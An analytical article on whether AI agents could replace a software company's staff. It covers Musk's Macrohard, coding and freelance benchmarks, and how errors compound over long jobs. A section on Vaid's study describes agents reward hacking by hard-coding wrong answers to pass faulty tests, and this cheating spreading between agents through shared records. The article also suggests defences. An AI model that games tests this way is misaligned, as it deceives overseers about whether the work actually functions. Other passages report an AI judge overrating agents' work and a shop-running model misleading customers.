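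His polite reply also made business sense. Microsoft sold xAI's model and had little to gain from arguing with the company, especially over Macrohard, which didn't yet have a product. A year later the relationship was even friendlier, and Grok was available inside Word and Excel.

### What Musk's companies bring to the contest

The joint project's most distinctive strength is Tesla's experience of controlling cars from live video. However, it isn't clear that slow clicking holds back the other companies' agents. If GPT-6 Astra spent ten of its 40 minutes per task reading the screen and using the mouse, and the other 30 reasoning and waiting for programs, then reading and clicking eight times as fast would save less than nine minutes. Tesla's approach would help much more with live work, such as guiding a customer through a program during a call.

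Computing power is a more general advantage. Forlini reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-6 Astra partly to give itself time to add capacity, because the model was so large. SpaceX owns some of the world's biggest data centres and could, in principle, serve a popular agent without rationing it. Leasing out capacity gives SpaceX a dependable income but also helps the companies it is trying to catch.

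OpenAI also has a lot of computing equipment. It trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. Data centres are necessary for a leading model but not sufficient, since xAI had large ones the whole time its own staff preferred Claude.

The cheap AI4 chip could matter more if Digital Optimus works as planned, because none of the four rivals has millions of its own chips in customers' cars. But most of an agent's cost may still come from the larger model, where Grok competes on price with models like GPT-6.2 Sol.

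xAI has lost many of the people who built its first models. Nolan notes that its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering also left in the year to February 2026. Building a new model takes researchers, but selling agents to a bank or a hospital also takes people who can negotiate contracts, explain security and stay long enough for customers to get to know them. Buying Cursor partly filled this gap by adding a working product and an experienced team.

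Being late may hurt xAI less than it seems. Forlini points out that most people still don't routinely have AI agents operate their computers. The accounting-software firm may already pay for a coding agent, but it has probably not chosen an agent to run its support desk, and one that arrived next year could still win that job. It would have to be clearly better, because by then the firm's programmers might have spent two years using Codex or Claude Code and would ask their existing supplier first.

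SpaceX's AI revenue includes rent from competitors, so total revenue doesn't show which company is ahead. A fair comparison would need the number of businesses paying for each agent and how many of them renewed after a year.

### Selling to software companies or replacing them

OpenAI has begun training its agents with the help of software companies. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with Ironclad, which makes contract-management software. The two companies choose difficult and valuable jobs from real contract work and turn them into tasks for training and testing OpenAI's models. The aim is for an agent to learn a business's rules, complete a multi-step job and check that the result meets the original request.

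For example, suppose a customer negotiating a contract asks for 90 days to pay instead of 30. An agent that has learned only how to use the software can find the payment clause and change the number. One that has also learned the company's rules would send the request to the finance department, which must approve anything over 60 days, and wait for a decision. Ironclad's staff know which of these rules people often get wrong, but xAI's contractors, recording everyday office tasks, mostly wouldn't.

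Ironclad takes a risk by cooperating with OpenAI. If OpenAI's agent becomes very good at contracts, customers might deal mainly with the agent and care less about which contract program it uses. But Ironclad can expect to keep its customers for now, and the agent will already be able to operate its program.

Macrohard would have had a much harder time recruiting such a partner because Musk had announced that he wanted to simulate software companies. A company would be foolish to teach its most valuable procedures to a business that planned to compete with it. SpaceX now has the same problem with its own customers. Many programmers who use Cursor work for software companies, which might wonder whether their code would help Macrohard. A contract could forbid that, but customers would have to trust SpaceX to honor it.

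Competing directly is attractive because the winner keeps the whole price the customer pays. If the accounting-software firm spent $500,000 a year on agents, the supplier would collect at most that sum. A Macrohard version of the firm could earn as much by winning 500 of its 20,000 customers at $1,000 each. But those 500 customers would expect correct payslips and somebody to call when the tax office wrote to them. The supplier of the agents could leave that work to the firm, and could sell the same agents to a thousand other firms without learning anything about payroll.

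The two strategies differ less in practice than in Musk's announcement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell tools, but a tool that lets a bakery write its own bookkeeping program competes with companies that sell bookkeeping software. The products SpaceX has sold, including Grok Bot and Cursor, are also tools.

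## Tests of whether AI agents can do a company's work

In 2023, two years before Musk announced Macrohard, ChatDev and MetaGPT used language models to simulate simple software companies. Copies of a model played roles such as product manager, programmer and tester, and passed documents and code to one another until they had a small program. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from December 2024, gave agents harder work. It put them in a simulated software firm with its own chat system and code repository and assigned them 175 tasks, including programming, finance and personnel work. The best agent initially completed 24% of them. Today's models are far better, and newer tests use real products and jobs that clients paid for.

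### Copying an existing program

In October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas released free imitations of Word, Excel and PowerPoint that he wrote with Claude Opus 5.5. He had already done the same for several Adobe programs. According to TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026), his version of Word looks almost identical to the original. It opens and saves Word files, tracks changes and fills in form letters from a list of names.

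Thomas's own counts show how much remains to be done.

| Copy | Progress by feature count | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| WordCraft | 88% of Word's ribbon commands | About 60% of Word's features |
| GridCraft | 89% of Excel's commands and about 98% of its worksheet functions | About 50% "ready for real work" |
| DeckCraft | 79% "feature parity" across 191 PowerPoint features | About 55% ready |

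The gap is widest for the Excel copy, which has nearly all the functions but is only half ready. An accountant needs those functions to work together in a large workbook that colleagues have edited for years, where one wrong total could matter more than many correct ones. All three programs are still early test versions. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) described that month's Adobe and Office clones as "mostly-functional".

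Thomas copied products, which is much less than reproducing the businesses that sell them. But one person with an AI subscription made substantial progress towards copying three of the world's best-known programs. Agents can do this partly because they can check their work against the original program.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) uses old video games to illustrate the advantage of work that agents can check themselves. Hobbyists try to recreate a game's source code, the text that programmers wrote, from the finished game. In the strictest version of the hobby, their code must produce a file identical to the original, byte for byte. An agent can therefore change a line, build the file, compare it with the original and try again for hours without anyone grading its work. One developer used 17 agents to rebuild a playable Call of Duty game from 2009.

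These projects make agents look a little more independent than they were, because volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games and AI mostly finished what was left. But the change was large enough that decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists followed one another's progress, announced in October that it was closing. Its administrator said AI had broken the community side of the work.

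An office program can't be checked as strictly as a game file. A developer can enter the same formula in Excel and in the copy and compare the answers, but comparing outputs doesn't show whether a new menu is easy to use. If the accounting-software firm wanted to invent a payroll program for building sites, it would have no original to compare against, so somebody would first have to find out what site managers needed and turn that into tests.

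*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, tests whether an AI agent can copy existing software. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. All 25 target programs take typed commands and return text, so a computer can compare the results character by character. Epoch AI hides about a third of the test cases on average, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers.

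Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of these programs, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Even at the $35 an hour assumed earlier for an office worker, two weeks of work would cost $2,800. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which the benchmark counts as a failure but would be a very good start for a real product.

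The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the early results with 56% and that every model failed to rebuild the most complex programs. The 19-day attempt in the title cost $2,600. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so agents could probably score well above 56% now. Some of the success may come from memory, because the target programs are public and the models may have seen their code in training. But memory is unlikely to explain most of it, because Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had memorised.

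Agents can sometimes improve on existing work as well as copy it. Faisal (2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*. The benchmark's makers took 48 computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution and gave an agent five hours without internet access to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original researchers' code on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra beat it on 22.

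This result weakens the idea that agents can only imitate. But the researchers had chosen the problem, and they could tell whether the agents' code was better than their own by running both on the same workloads. Agents seem to do best when success is easy to measure, whether or not the answer already exists, and much of what a software company has to invent is harder to measure.

### Changing a program that people already use

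Most programmers at the accounting-software firm would spend their time changing the existing product. A good change should work, follow the conventions of the rest of the code, reuse what is already there and come with tests that would catch future faults.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure whether AI agents can write code that software projects would accept. More than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source program, built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, they also defined what makes a change "mergeable", or good enough to accept. An agent's change scores zero if it fails any essential requirement. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score based on which of the other requirements it meets.

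| Version | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.6% | 47.5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 42.8% | 28.6% | 26.3% |

The newer version has stricter requirements and larger tasks from more projects. Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on it and Grok 4.7 scored 19 points lower, so it shows more clearly Grok's relative weakness at the work Macrohard would have needed. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores combine many requirements, so 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept that share of the changes.

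Many of the failures involve unstated requirements. Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, whose instructions specify the exact functions to build, the cases to handle and a speed at least 5,000 times that of the original. For example, a customer who reports that the payroll page rejects employees without a middle name won't mention that the pension page has the same fault. A thorough programmer would check for it anyway, and FrontierCode penalises agents that fix only the reported fault.

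Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products. But it finds that models still struggle to work out what a user wants and to foresee the long-term effects of a change, which forces people to step in.

### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, data analysis and software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

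When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on only six of the projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 38 projects, or 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, while Grok 4 had scored 2.1% in earlier tests. Some of the improvement came from a better harness, which gave the newer agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out.

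The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average professional's fee. The actual cost was probably lower because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. But a business would also have to pay somebody to find the 38 successes among the 240 results.

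Judging an agent's work could take expertise. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed the mismatch until the builder opened the model.

Agents did no worse on projects that took professionals a long time than on quick ones. They could finish hours of coding in minutes but failed at tasks such as transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This complicates Musk's plan to start with easy jobs and "march up the difficulty curve", because the jobs that are hard for agents may not be the ones that are hard for people.

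In OpenAI's GDPval, on which Grok 4.7 scored well in September, professionals compare the results of tasks from 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside two other benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained to show that agents could take over a whole profession. For example, a task might be to list the risks in a given contract, but a company lawyer also has to notice when the sales team is about to sign a contract she hasn't seen.

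Epoch AI tried to include more of this context by testing agents on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards that Epoch AI applies to people. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI failed every task that one researcher took from his own job.

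Work that scores 65% may still be unusable. A payroll with the right names, salaries and dates but the wrong tax might meet most of the listed requirements, but the firm couldn't send it out. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a research organisation and its work may be unusually demanding, so agents could do better at routine customer questions.

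### Running a shop

In 2025, in a test called Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic. It lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The project did better later that year with newer models and tools, though staff could still talk the agents into bad deals.

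Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the shop, also created Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for months. In the first version, some models made good profits on average, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order.

Those models are now far out of date, so their losses are no guide to what a current model would earn, but the way they failed is still relevant. None of the decisions was difficult, and the model running the shop might have scored well on a test that presented them one at a time. The business lost money because the model did not keep making sensible decisions over several weeks while customers tried to get a better deal.

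### How errors build up

Small errors build up in any long job, as they do over many turns of the screenshot loop. Suppose the accounting-software firm needs 100 steps to update its program for a new tax year, and the steps build on one another. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 right about 37% of the time.

Checking each step improves those odds, by an amount that depends on which errors the checkers miss. The chance of a perfect job is:

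*S* = (1 − *e* × *m*)ⁿ

Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *m* is the share of errors that the checkers miss and *n* is the number of steps. The formula assumes that the checkers never reject good work and that the agent's second attempt is correct. In the last two rows of the table, the checkers have the same false information as the agent, so they miss half of its errors every time and catch 90% of the rest.

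| Checking | Share of errors missed (*m*) | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| One checker | 10% | 90% |
| Two checkers that miss different errors | 1% | 99% |
| One checker that shares half the agent's errors | 55% | 58% |
| Two checkers that share the same half | 50.5% | 60% |

A second checker that shares the agent's errors raises the chance of success by only about two percentage points, and adding a hundred more would not raise it above 61%. For example, if the agent and all its checkers learned last year's tax rate in training, they will all wrongly approve a payslip that uses it. A checker that looks up the current rate on the tax office's website would help more than any number of copies of the same model.

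Repeating the whole job can also work. An agent with a 37% chance of success needs an average of 2.7 attempts to succeed once, and five attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one success. This suits copying programs, because an automatic test can identify the successful attempt and the failures do no harm, but not paying 400 suppliers, because the first failed attempt may already have sent the money.

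The Remote Labor Index gives an example of an AI checker with the same weakness as the AI agents it checks. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it to match their verdicts on earlier models. When the center tried the judge on two new models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

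The judge would have accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's results on 240 projects, but people thought only 15 were good enough, so at least 28 of the 43 would have disappointed a client. The Center for AI Safety explains that a good judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which is what the agents are worst at. The bathroom picture would fool a judge that couldn't examine the 3D model behind it.

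The judge did rank the models roughly correctly, so it could help a developer choose between two agents. The critic that worked alongside the agents improved their results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. So agents can be useful checkers, but the firm shouldn't treat their approval as proof that work is ready for a customer.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The calculation above treats the agents' errors as unintentional. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents see a fellow agent cheat by reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

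Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit correct code that failed, report the faulty test, or cheat by making its program give the wrong answer that the test expected.

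Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which was marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The study's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, so 408 agents working for three rounds appear as 1,224.

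Other models behaved very differently. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

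Seeing a cheat accepted seems to show agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone do it. Examples also had an effect without permission, since most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

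For a company like Macrohard, the most worrying experiment used an AI reviewer. The reviewer, another gpt-5.6-luna agent, approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Better reviewing could hardly have helped, because the cheats spread through the record of work the reviewer had already rejected.

The accounting-software firm could easily run into this. Suppose somebody enters last year's tax figure in a test for the payroll program. Correct code then fails the test, so an agent adds a line that returns the old figure for the test's sample employee. If automatic tests are the only check, the change goes through. The next agent finds the line in the shared code and does the same for a pension test. After a few weeks every test passes, and nobody can tell from the results which parts of the program work.

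A large firm would have many more agents reading one another's work. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This happened without the networks labelling any submission as accepted.

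Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned others in time. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached only 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings arrive before acceptance. Hidden tests are easy to produce for a copy of an existing program, as MirrorCode shows, but for a new product someone has to write correct ones.

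A company could also limit the damage by replacing its agents often. Agents that had seen a cheat get accepted went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. The firm would lose some of what the old agent had learned about the job, but replacing an agent is much easier than replacing a department of people with bad habits.

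This would probably happen less often in an ordinary company than it did in the experiments. Every task was a programming problem whose tests an honest agent couldn't pass, whereas most of a real firm's tests are passable, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The study doesn't cover support or accounting, where an agent could also game its targets, for example by closing a ticket without solving the customer's problem. It would be worth repeating the experiments in those areas.

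### Which jobs the tests cover

The table compares the evidence with the 100 jobs at the accounting-software firm.

| Function | Staff | What the tests cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35 | Copying programs, changing existing ones | Deciding what customers need, maintaining one product for years |
| Testing | 10 | Comparing a copy with its original, reviewing code for cheats | Judging whether a new product is any good |
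| Support | 25 | Separate customer-service tasks in GDPval | Months of work with the same customers |
| Sales | 20 | Separate sales tasks in GDPval, some advertising work in the Remote Labor Index | Finding buyers and winning their trust |
| Legal | 3 | Separate documents and questions | Spotting problems nobody has raised, taking responsibility for advice |
| Finance | 7 | Separate accounting tasks in GDPval | Running a payroll or closing the accounts month after month |

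The evidence that agents can do the work is by far the strongest for coding and testing, but those jobs account for only 45 of the 100 staff. For support, the best evidence from real customers is still SpaceXSI's account of its own department, where people approved some of the work. Project Vend is the only trial here in which an agent ran a business with real customers, and that business was a snack shop, which is very different from a software firm.

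The tests also mostly leave out coordination between these jobs. Suppose a support agent promises a bakery that the program will handle tips by March. The promise has to reach a coding agent, a manager has to decide whether to keep it, and if March passes without the feature, the company may owe the bakery a refund. Each agent could do well on its own benchmark even if the company failed to deliver the feature on time. SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Galaxy brought several of these functions together, but it lasted only three days.
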